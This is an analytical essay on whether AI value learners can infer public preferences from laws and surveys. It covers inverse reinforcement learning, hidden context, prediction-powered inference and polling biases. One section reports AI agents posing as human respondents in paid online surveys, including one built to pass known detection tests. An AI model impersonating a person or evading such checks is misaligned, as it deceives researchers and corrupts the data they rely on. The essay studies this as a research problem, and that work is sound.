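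### What the law leaves unsaid

Statutes mostly prohibit conduct and rarely describe what people should admire or hope for. In most American states, a passer-by has no general legal duty to help a stranger who is drowning. Vermont requires people to help someone in grave danger if they can do so safely, but the maximum fine for failing to help is $100. A value learner that measured moral importance by penalties would estimate that Vermonters care little about whether someone helps a drowning stranger, and that people in most other states don't care at all. More plausibly, legislators think the duty is hard to enforce, or that decent people will help without a law.

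Governments encourage some good things, usually with money. American taxpayers can deduct gifts to charity, for example, which suggests that the public approves of giving. But the deduction covers gifts to both opera houses and food banks, so it provides almost no evidence about which kind of giving people think is better. An AI system helping someone decide what to do with her savings or her life would need to know which good options people think are better more often than it would need to know what is illegal.

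The absence of a law is even harder to interpret. People may be content with things as they are, or not care, or want a law that the legislature can't agree on. For example, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems had become law as of December 4. A learner that took Congress's inaction to mean the public was content would be wrong about what most people think.

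Given the poll, public contentment probably doesn't explain the lack of a law, but that doesn't mean deadlock does. Congress may need more time. The poll also doesn't show that 64 percent of Americans support any of the three proposals, which differ a great deal. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This last proposal is closest to what the poll asked about, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still distrust the government to set the pace, or prefer that companies slow down voluntarily.

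The answer also depends on which legislatures the collection covers. Kolt and colleagues cite laws on the risks of advanced AI passed by California and New York. A learner with only the US Code would find no sign of this concern. One with the state codes would find it in two large states, but would have to decide how to interpret the absence of such laws in the others.

Including failed bills would help somewhat, because a failed bill shows that at least one legislator thought the problem was worth raising. *Pile of Law* includes bills introduced in Congress from 2013 to 2021. But one member can introduce a bill that hardly anyone wants, and a problem that troubles millions of people may never appear in any bill.

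## What a learner can infer from laws alone

Even a complete collection of statutes, each dated to the vote that enacted it, shows only what legislatures did. A value learner has to infer what people wanted from those decisions. How well it can do this depends on what it knows about how legislatures turn preferences into laws.

### Two publics with the same laws

A very simple model of lawmaking is enough to show the difficulty. Give each bill a score:

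score = *w* × public support + (1 − *w*) × organized support.

Both kinds of support run from 0 to 100, and *w*, the weight the legislature gives to the public, runs from 0 to 1. The bill becomes law if its score is above 50. In the first of two hypothetical countries, the legislature mostly follows the public (*w* = 0.8). In the second, it mostly follows organized interests (*w* = 0.2).

| Bill | First country: public / organized support | Second country: public / organized support | Score in both | Becomes law? |
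|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on credit-card late fees | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 62 | Yes |
| Deposit on bottles | 60 / 20 | 20 / 60 | 52 | Yes |
| Sugar tariff | 35 / 80 | 80 / 35 | 44 | No |
| Longer copyright | 30 / 90 | 90 / 30 | 42 | No |

The first country's public gets its way on all four bills and the second's on none, but the two countries have the same laws. More bills wouldn't help a learner tell the countries apart, because every bill in one could have a mirror image in the other. If the margin of each vote depends on the score, a record of the votes wouldn't help either.

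*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI systems that learn preferences from an archive. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The method has the same input in both worlds, so if it gives the first world's answer 70 percent of the time, it can give the second world's answer at most 30 percent of the time. A longer archive of the same kind does not lower this minimum error rate.

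Card companies don't lobby for caps on their own fees, so the second country is absurd. We know this from outside the statutes, and it helps a lot. The score is a weighted average, so it can be above 50 only if public or organized support is above 50. If the learner knows that organized support for the cap was 30, it can conclude that most of the public was in favor, whatever the value of *w*. This is McAdams's narrow claim about laws that pass over organized opposition. Similarly, a bill that failed despite strong organized support must have lacked majority public support. But when organized interests wanted a law and got it, the learner can't tell what the public thought without knowing more about *w*.

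### Wants and mistakes

The same problem arises with individual people. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds, or he may know the odds and enjoy the draw. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. So even a perfect record of what someone does can't rule out any account of what he wants.

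If we treat the public's preferences as the reward function and the legislature as the planner, three extreme accounts fit any set of laws:

- The public wants exactly the laws it has, and the legislature always obeys.
- The public wants the opposite of every law, and the legislature always defies it.
- The public doesn't care, and the legislature would have passed the same laws anyway.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The three extreme accounts are about as short as possible, since each adds almost nothing to the list of laws. A realistic account is probably much longer. For a person, it would have to specify each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what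 people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. An account of a legislature would have to cover committee chairs, vetoes and lobbies. Even a realistic account has an opposite of about the same length, in which the public's wants and the legislature's response to them are both reversed. A learner designed to prefer short explanations could easily settle on the first account in the list, which is roughly what an uncritical reader of statutes assumes.

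An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

They conclude that a learner can't derive everything it needs from observation alone. It also needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting foolishly. Legislatures are easier than individuals in one way, since we can ask voters what they want in a survey or a referendum. We still have to assume that voters mean what they tell us, but that is a much weaker assumption than that their laws reflect what they want.

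### When the learner misunderstands the legislature

The standard way to infer wants from actions is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner assumes a behavioral model, a rule for how an agent's wants lead to its actions, and works out which reward function would produce the observed actions under that rule. If the rule is wrong, the behavioral model is misspecified.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the most common models can be before they lead to false conclusions. One assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and it tolerates no misspecification at all. Another, the Boltzmann model, assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often. For a legislature deciding whether to pass a law, the Boltzmann model is

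chance of passing = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much more the public values having the law than not having it, and *β* is how reliably the legislature acts on that difference. This model is more forgiving. It will find the best course of action even if the formula is wrong, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. But it will rank all the possible courses of action correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of *β*.

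State legislatures don't meet even the easier condition. When a majority favored one of the seven policies that Hare and Monogan studied, the state had that policy only 38 percent of the time, so the most common response to majority support was not to have the policy. Putting 0.38 into the formula gives *βd* = ln(0.38/0.62), or about −0.49. The learner would infer that the public mildly opposed these policies, even though a majority favored each one.

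Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how heavily the agent discounts the future. Suppose a legislature rejects a flood barrier that would cost $100 million now and pay off in ten years. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 2 percent a year will infer that the public values the protection at less than $122 million. But if legislators worried about the next election discount at 15 percent, they would reject the barrier even if the public valued it at $400 million. Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward function to lead to exactly the right choices, and they expect small errors in the discount rate to do less harm. But a later analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concluded that the method can be highly sensitive to a wrong behavioral model.

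The learner gets no warning if its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the calculation still gives a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's real one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, notes that anything the model leaves out, such as a traveler's beliefs or constraints, can end up in the inferred reward. A driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed will seem to dislike the bridge. In the same way, a state that needs a two-thirds vote to raise taxes will seem to have residents who especially dislike taxes.

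*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent is already good at getting what it wants, and studies agents that start out making mistakes and improve. It proves that some methods can recover such an agent's preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. An agent that improves is a better model of American states, whose policies follow public opinion slowly over decades, though the gap between policy and opinion on the minimum wage hasn't narrowed.

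Experiments could help too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests watching how people's behavior changes when their environment does. *Citizens United* was roughly such an experiment on legislatures, so the laws that changed afterward provide some evidence about *w*. But seeing the agent in more environments doesn't by itself solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The *Citizens United* comparison is useful because researchers have good reason to think they know which part of the process the ruling changed.

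### Whom the legislature was listening to

The text of a law also doesn't record whose wishes the legislature was following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the data the learner sees. The paper studies how developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers.

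Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20 percent badly need it and value it at 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should provide it. But 80 percent of users will choose an answer without it, and the chatbot will learn to leave it out. They prove that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, show which option has the higher average value.

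Standard training instead ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives people are offered. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
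|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

A popular training method correctly ranks option 2 above option 1 when option 3 makes up 2 percent of the alternatives offered, but reverses that ranking when option 3 makes up 4 percent, even with infinite data. Shirali and colleagues then estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking on 306 of them.

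In a legislature, whoever controls the agenda decides which alternatives come to a vote. If a value learner treated each vote as a comparison, a committee chair could change what it inferred about the public by choosing different bills, without changing anyone's mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's choices always reflects some rule for combining them, so the result isn't a neutral "human preference".

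Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous yes-or-no answers reveal only which way people lean overall. An even split could mean that everyone is torn, that half are firmly on each side, or that nobody has an opinion and people answered at random because they had to. Asking the same people twice would help. If two random people disagree half the time but one person asked twice contradicts herself only 10 percent of the time, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Letting people decline to answer would show how many have no opinion.

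Statutes rarely provide either kind of information. When a law expires unless renewed, the legislature has to decide much the same question again, but most laws don't expire. The lack of a law could reflect either opposition or indifference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context by estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Their model explained 89 percent of the variation in value when trained on the helpfulness judgments and 77 percent when trained on the harmlessness judgments, but only 53 percent when trained on both. A value learner might use a similar drop to flag areas of law where something outside the text affects the results, but the drop wouldn't show whether the cause was a lobby or a real difference of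 opinion between regions.

### Ten states and one threshold

Laws can be informative even when they match majority opinion poorly. Suppose support for a policy in ten states is 42, 46, 52, 56, 60, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80 percent, and each state adopts it only if support is above 70 percent, so three states do. Policy matches majority opinion in only five of the ten states, but every state that adopts the policy has majority support for it. Five of the seven states without the policy also have a majority in favor.

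As with the leaf-blower bans, a learner that takes the lack of a law as a sign of opposition will be wrong about those five states. A learner that knows the threshold will conclude only that support is above 70 percent in the three states with the law and no higher than that in the others. If it also knows how much opinion usually varies between states, it can estimate average support. If opinion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, which is about right for these ten states, an average of about 64 percent would put three states in ten above 70 percent. The true average is 61.6 percent.

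If the learner wrongly assumes that states adopt the policy at 50 percent support, it will estimate from the same three laws that average support is about 44 percent, which would mean most people are opposed. Any error in the assumed threshold shifts the estimate by the same amount. The pattern of adoptions fits both thresholds equally well, so the learner can't use it to find the right one.

Real adoptions are less reliable signs of support than these, and the lack of a law can be just as misleading. In Hare and Monogan's data, 77 percent of adoptions had majority support, but so did 59 percent of non-adoptions.

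Lobbying will also make the threshold differ from one policy to another. In the scoring model, a legislature that gives equal weight to the public and to organized interests will pass a bill with organized support of 30 only if public support is above 70. If organized support is 80, public support only has to be above 20. A learner that applied one threshold to every law would tend to overestimate public support for the laws that lobbies wanted and underestimate it for the ones they opposed.

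### Random error and systematic tilt

More data averages out random differences between laws and public opinion, such as a popular bill failing because a scandal broke the week of the vote, but it doesn't remove differences that consistently favor the same side.

Suppose people in many towns want landlords to give tenants 60 days' notice before an eviction. Local laws vary randomly around that preference, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and lobbying by landlords shortens every notice period by eight days. The laws will average about 52 days. With 25 laws, the random error in the average is typically 20/√25, or four days, so the learner's estimate would be roughly 44 to 60 days, which just includes the correct value of 60. With 400 laws, the random error falls to one day and the estimate narrows to 50 to 54 days, so the extra data makes the learner confident in a range that excludes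 the correct value.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows that enough data can overcome purely random error, as long as fewer than half the choices in the data are wrong. The paper studies the reverse of the value learner's problem. It assumes that we know how much each person gains from each possible decision, and examines whether we can learn from past choices how a policymaker weighs one person against another. For example, a policymaker might prefer a decision that gives two people 3 and 0, because the total is higher, or one that gives them 1 each, because both gain something. If a proportion *ρ* of the choices are wrong at random, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2*ρ*)², which is about 1.6 if 10 percent are wrong and 25 if 40 percent are.

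Siththaranjan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hidden context. If it affects every option independently and with the same random spread, standard training will usually still rank the options by their average value. Lobbying doesn't meet this condition, because lobbyists push for particular options. Errors also aren't random if many laws share them, as when 15 states copy the same exemption from one model bill.

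As with the minimum wage, a uniform bias does less harm if the learner only needs to rank places. If landlords' influence shortens every town's notice period by eight days, the learner can still tell which towns want longer ones.

But training can make a small tilt much larger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of what people really find acceptable and a feature that the data happens to reward. Suppose a system is initially equally likely to choose either of two options. The public rates the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, but organized interests rate the first at 0 and the second at 1. If the learned reward gives the public's ratings a weight of 0.8 and the interests' ratings a weight of 0.2, the options score 0.48 and 0.52. A system that optimizes this reward mildly might choose the second option 60 percent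 of the time. If it optimizes ten times as hard, it will choose the second option 98 percent of the time, even though the public prefers the first.

### Facts from outside the law

A learner can recover much more with some evidence besides the laws. Suppose surveys and lobbying records cover two bills that passed. The first had public support of 70 and organized support of 30, so *w* must be above 0.5. The second had public support of 40 and organized support of 80, so *w* must be below 0.75.

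The learner can estimate a range for public support in the ten states discussed earlier without surveying them, provided it knows that organized support for the policy is 30 in each. If *w* could be anything, the adoption threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent public support, and average support anywhere from about 44 to 94 percent. The two surveyed bills narrow the threshold to between 57 and 70 percent, and average support to between 50 and 64 percent. The learner can therefore conclude that the public is at worst evenly divided on the policy, even though only three of the ten states have adopted it.

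*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses the same idea to correct for peer pressure in group decisions. Members vote both publicly and privately, and the difference between the two votes shows how much they influence each other. The public votes alone are then enough to estimate what the group really wants.

For laws, the learner would need to know four things: what the public thinks about a sample of bills, where organized interests stood on each bill, how much opinion varies between states, and whether the same *w* applies to bills that nobody surveyed. Surveys and lobbying records can supply much of the first three. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, and McAdams expects legislators to pay the most attention to voters on those issues. If *w* is 0.3 on an obscure policy, the threshold in the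 ten states would be about 97 percent, and the learner would greatly underestimate public support for the policy. To check whether *w* differs on obscure laws, a developer would have to measure opinion on some of them as well.

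## Correcting the record with opinion surveys

A developer who has surveys on some issues can use them to correct what a value learner infers from the law on others. Suppose a learner reads the law on 1,000 issues, taking each regulation as a sign that most people favor it and each missing regulation as a sign that they don't. It concludes that the public favors regulation on 600 of them. Surveys cover 100 of the issues. The learner infers majority support for regulation on 58 of these, but the surveys find it on only 45. Suppose also that the law and the surveys agree on 55 of the 100, which is within the range political scientists have found for American states.

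### Dropping laws and weighting them

The simplest correction is to drop the laws that conflict with polls, or to give them less weight. Here the developer would discard 45 of the 100 surveyed issues. The learner's data would then show majority support on 571 of the remaining 955 issues, or 59.8 percent, so its estimate would hardly change. Dropping laws removes errors only on issues where a survey had already supplied the answer, not on the other 900.

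A more useful approach is to estimate which kinds of law track opinion and weight each kind accordingly. This is one way to set the weights for "expressive power" that Nay left as an open problem. Suppose 40 of the surveyed issues are prominent moral questions, on which law and opinion agree 70 percent of the time, and the other 60 concern business regulation, on which they agree 45 percent of the time. The learner could then weight a gambling law that no pollster has asked about fairly heavily as evidence of opinion, and give almost no weight to a law on trucking permits.

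With only 100 issues, the developer can estimate the match rate for each kind of law only roughly. If the issues are sorted into ten kinds of law with ten issues each, a kind whose true match rate is 55 percent has about a one in four chance of scoring 70 percent or more by luck. The rates may also change over time. Hare and Monogan found that the advantage of states with citizen initiatives had mostly disappeared within six years.

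### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the overall estimate instead of individual laws. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system and a few expensive measurements. Here the predictions are what the learner infers from statutes, and the measurements are the surveys. The method finds the average error of the predictions on the surveyed issues and subtracts it from the estimate for all of them:

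corrected figure = 60 − (58 − 45) = 47 percent.

The same sum can be written as 45 + (60 − 58). The 45 comes from the surveys, and the statutes add only two points, because regulation is slightly more common across all 1,000 issues than among the surveyed ones.

The 95 percent margin of error is

±1.96 × √(variance of the prediction errors / surveyed issues + variance of the predictions / all issues).

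In this example the margin is about 13 points. If the developer used the surveys alone, the estimate would be 45 percent with a margin of about 10 points, so adding the statutes makes the estimate less precise. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that this happens when the predictions are poor. Statutes and surveys would have to agree on about 76 percent of issues, rather than the 55 percent in this example, before adding the statutes improved precision.

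Song and colleagues also describe a refinement that gives less weight to poor predictions. It would multiply the two-point adjustment by about 0.11, giving an estimate of 45.2 percent. The statutes would then improve precision about as much as surveying one more issue.

The method has done better at predicting individual people's answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied it to 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census data on many more people. Predicting answers from people's personal traits improved estimates of averages as much as surveying 7 to 12 percent more people would have. Language models' predictions helped less.

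Even when it works, prediction-powered inference corrects only the average. It would show that the public favors regulation on about 47 percent of issues, but not which regulations lack support. A system needs that detail to decide what to do in a particular situation, so it would still need weights for different kinds of law.

### When polled issues aren't typical

The correction also assumes that the surveyed issues are representative, but they usually aren't, because pollsters mostly ask about controversial ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 issues are prominent and all the surveys come from that group. On prominent issues, the statutes overstate support for regulation by 13 points, as before. On the 800 obscure ones, trade associations have blocked popular rules, so the public favors regulation on 70 percent of them while the estimate from statutes is 60.5 percent. The true figure for all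 1,000 issues is then 65 percent. The correction lowers the estimate from 60 percent to 47 percent, which increases the error from 5 points to 18.

The margin of error doesn't reflect this, and more polls on prominent issues wouldn't help. A developer who knew how an issue's chance of being polled depended on, say, newspaper coverage could give extra weight to the least-covered issues that pollsters did ask about. Song and colleagues describe such methods, but they require every kind of issue to have some chance of being in the sample, and many provisions on licensing and procurement have practically none.

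The more dependable solution is to pick issues at random from the statute book and commission surveys on them. But then people would have to answer questions about provisions they have never heard of.

### What people tell pollsters

People often answer survey questions about laws they have never heard of. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. A survey of randomly chosen provisions would collect many such answers. Offering a "no opinion" option reduces them.

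Wording can change survey answers even on familiar subjects. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, has asked some people whether the government spends too little on "welfare" and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, roughly a quarter of the first group said yes, compared with more than 60 percent of the second. A developer could therefore find either minority or large majority support for more spending, depending on which phrase they chose.

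Fewer people now answer surveys. The Pew Research Center reported that the response rate to its telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. A low rate does no harm if the people who answer are like those who don't, but small differences between the two groups matter. If 60 percent of the public favors a policy, and 5 percent of supporters and 6 percent of opponents answer the phone, measured support will be 56 percent. Pollsters adjust for traits such as age and education, but this removes the error only to the extent that those traits explain who answers.

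Opinion can also change when people face a real decision. Matsusaka notes that early polls on ballot measures don't reliably predict the final vote. In September 2012, a USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times poll found that 61 percent of California voters favored mandatory labels on genetically modified food. In November, about 51 percent voted against them. Matsusaka suggests that polls of uninformed voters can misrepresent what they would really want, and these voters had certainly heard more arguments by November. But food and farming companies had paid for many of those arguments, and opponents outspent supporters by about five to one. The November result is a better guide than the poll to how people vote after a campaign, but not obviously to their values.

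### Answers from AI agents

Many surveys now recruit people online and pay them, which gives people a reason to have AI agents pose as respondents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an agent he had built could give coherent answers and pass his checks.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They then used the five tests that best separated the two groups on respondents from seven online platforms. The share who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent of those tested in person.

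A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found much less, flagging under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent on Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objected that outside researchers couldn't check the company's detection tool.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as contamination. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get a chatbot's help with an answer, agents that complete a survey once someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey panel with no human involved. They argue that nobody has shown the last kind working at scale. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sensible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who look up answers or paste in text may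 fail their tests too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that they used AI. Some bad data involves no AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell Mechanical Turk identities to get paid for surveys.

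How much AI agents distort a survey depends on their share of the sample, which varies by platform. Suppose half of real respondents favor a rule and AI agents give answers favoring it 90 percent of the time. Measured support will be about 52 percent if agents make up 6 percent of the sample, and about 66 percent if they make up 41 percent. Using the second survey to correct the record could easily be worse than leaving the record uncorrected.

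For now, developers can avoid most of this by choosing samples carefully. Agents can't sign themselves up for panels that recruit by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Cost also gives some protection. The one agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught was built with full knowledge of their tests, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That protection will weaken if agents get cheaper to run.

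### Asking a language model instead

A developer might also ask a language model what the public would say instead of surveying people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models this way in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They reported each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. The right-hand column of this table converts their figures into the typical error on a question that splits the public 60 to 40.

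| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model, older surveys | 6 | 20 points |
| Best model, older surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model, polls from after its training | 49 | 7 points |
| The same question in a poll a few weeks earlier | 286 | 3 points |
| A random sample of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a typical error of 7 points would get the majority wrong on a 60–40 question about one time in thirteen. But the errors are uneven. In the older surveys, the tenth of questions that the best model predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error, and the model did worse on surveys from Africa and Latin America.

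Asking more models hardly helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all 16 combined were only as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

Asking a model to play individual people doesn't help much either. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, on 84 policy questions. It compared asking the model directly for a group's distribution of answers with having it answer 20 times as a member of that group. Asking directly gave the more accurate distribution 77 percent of the time, partly because the simulated individuals agreed with one another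 too much.

Answers from real people make the simulations considerably better. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that even a small number of human responses can reduce their bias. Bang and colleagues asked the best model about subgroups of the public and found its estimates as informative as surveying 27 members of each group. When they also told the model how the whole public had answered, that number rose to 163. A developer could use such estimates to find questions on which groups disagree, and then test the learner on those questions.

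Bang and colleagues could score models only on questions that pollsters had asked, so none of this shows how well models would predict opinion on obscure provisions, where a developer would need the predictions most. A model trained on statutes may also infer public opinion partly from the laws, and so repeat the errors that the survey was supposed to correct.

### Do statutes beat polls?

Nay is right that survey results depend on wording and sampling, and that pollsters ignore most of what statutes cover. Statutes are also more detailed than surveys, because legislators vote on the exact text.

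Background checks for gun buyers provide some of the best evidence for his view. The politicians in Broockman and Skovron's study guessed that 48 percent of their constituents supported checks on all gun sales, while support in surveys was 84 percent. But when Maine voted on a background-check measure in 2016, only 48 percent voted for it. Nevada's passed the same day with just over 50 percent, and Washington's had passed in 2014 with 59 percent. All three results were closer to the politicians' guess than to the surveys. Supporters outspent opponents in all three states, so money doesn't explain the shortfall. Results from three states aren't enough to conclude that the politicians were right about the whole country, and voters may have liked the principle but disliked how the measures treated transfers between private owners. Still, a learner that took 84 percent as the support for any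 particular background-check law would probably overestimate that law's support.

Most of the other evidence favors surveys. Researchers were already using MRP to estimate opinion in each state years before Nay wrote that polls aren't available at the local level. His objection that surveys of people's moral judgments are "almost immediately outdated" applies more strongly to statutes, since a pollster can repeat a survey a month later, while Arizona's 1864 abortion ban was still in its statute book in 2024.

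More importantly, the politicians whom Walgrave and colleagues interviewed misjudged public support by 17.6 points on average. The best language models' error is typically well below that on a question that splits the public 60–40, even when they haven't seen a poll on it. The two studies used different questions and countries, so the comparison is rough. But a careful survey of 1,000 people could have several points of bias on top of its random error and still be much more accurate than the politicians.

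Polls can't improve on statutes as evidence of public preferences on issues that nobody has surveyed, but legislators also have little reason to follow public opinion on those issues. Statutes are probably better evidence than polls in a narrower set of cases, such as when voters have upheld a law in a referendum, because they have judged the text itself after hearing arguments on both sides.

### Opinions that come from parties and laws

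Using surveys to correct statutes works best if public opinion is independent of the people who write the statutes, but often it isn't. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When he didn't mention the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When he told students which party supported the plan, they tended to side with their own party whatever the plan contained.

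Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found something similar outside the classroom in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They used Donald Trump's habit of taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Republicans became more supportive of a policy, whether liberal or conservative, when they heard that Trump favored it.

In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), however, John Bullock gave people a substantial description of a policy as well as the parties' positions, and the policy's content generally affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did. Party influence is therefore likely to be strongest on the obscure and complicated issues where people know little else, and these make up most of the statute book.

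A learner that only needs to know what people think today can use their opinions whatever their source. But when the same influence shapes both laws and opinions, errors are harder to detect. Suppose an industry persuades a party's leaders to oppose a rule, and the leaders then persuade their voters. Both the statutes and the surveys will show opposition, so a developer who compares them will find no conflict to correct. The match also would not show that the legislature had listened to the public.

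Laws can also change opinion, though not always as their supporters hope. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 Americans repeatedly before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in favor of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. This fits McAdams's idea that people treat law as evidence of what others think, although this ruling came from unelected judges.

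Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found larger changes among roughly a million visitors to a website that tests people for bias. In states that legalized same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast afterwards as before, while in states that never did, it rose after the Supreme Court's ruling. The visitors were volunteers, and other things were changing in those states, so the law may not have caused all of these shifts in bias. The study still gives developers another reason to record whether each survey came before or after the law.

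### Deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to measure what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue and discuss it. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with one another, and then take the same survey again. The process addresses the problem of people making up opinions on the spot, and it makes party labels less important by giving people other information to base their answers on.

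In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Texas at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent, and support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66 to 34 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. A separate group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after the event, which helps rule out the week's news as the cause.

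These changes are far larger than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. If the second set of answers is closer to what people value, a learner trained on ordinary surveys would be badly wrong about some issues, and so would statutes corrected with those surveys. But the briefing materials, the experts and the presence of polite strangers may have influenced the second set of answers, and the 79 percent still better describes what Republicans outside the room thought. A developer would have to decide whether the system should learn the opinions people have or the ones they would reach after a weekend of discussion.

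Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is also much too expensive to repeat for thousands of provisions. A developer could afford it for perhaps a few dozen, and would learn most by choosing them at random from the obscure parts of the statute book, where people answering ordinary polls mostly guess.

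## Whether weighting laws by surveys is legitimate

Even a perfect survey might not entitle a developer to change what an AI system learns from the law. Suppose a state bans liquor sales on Sundays, and a careful survey finds that 70 percent of its residents want the ban repealed. If the ban matters to a value learner because it records what people want, the survey is a better record, and the learner should conclude that most residents don't mind Sunday sales. But if the ban matters because elected legislators passed it by a fair vote, the survey is no reason to give it less weight, and a developer who does so replaces the legislature's authority with that of whoever designed the survey.

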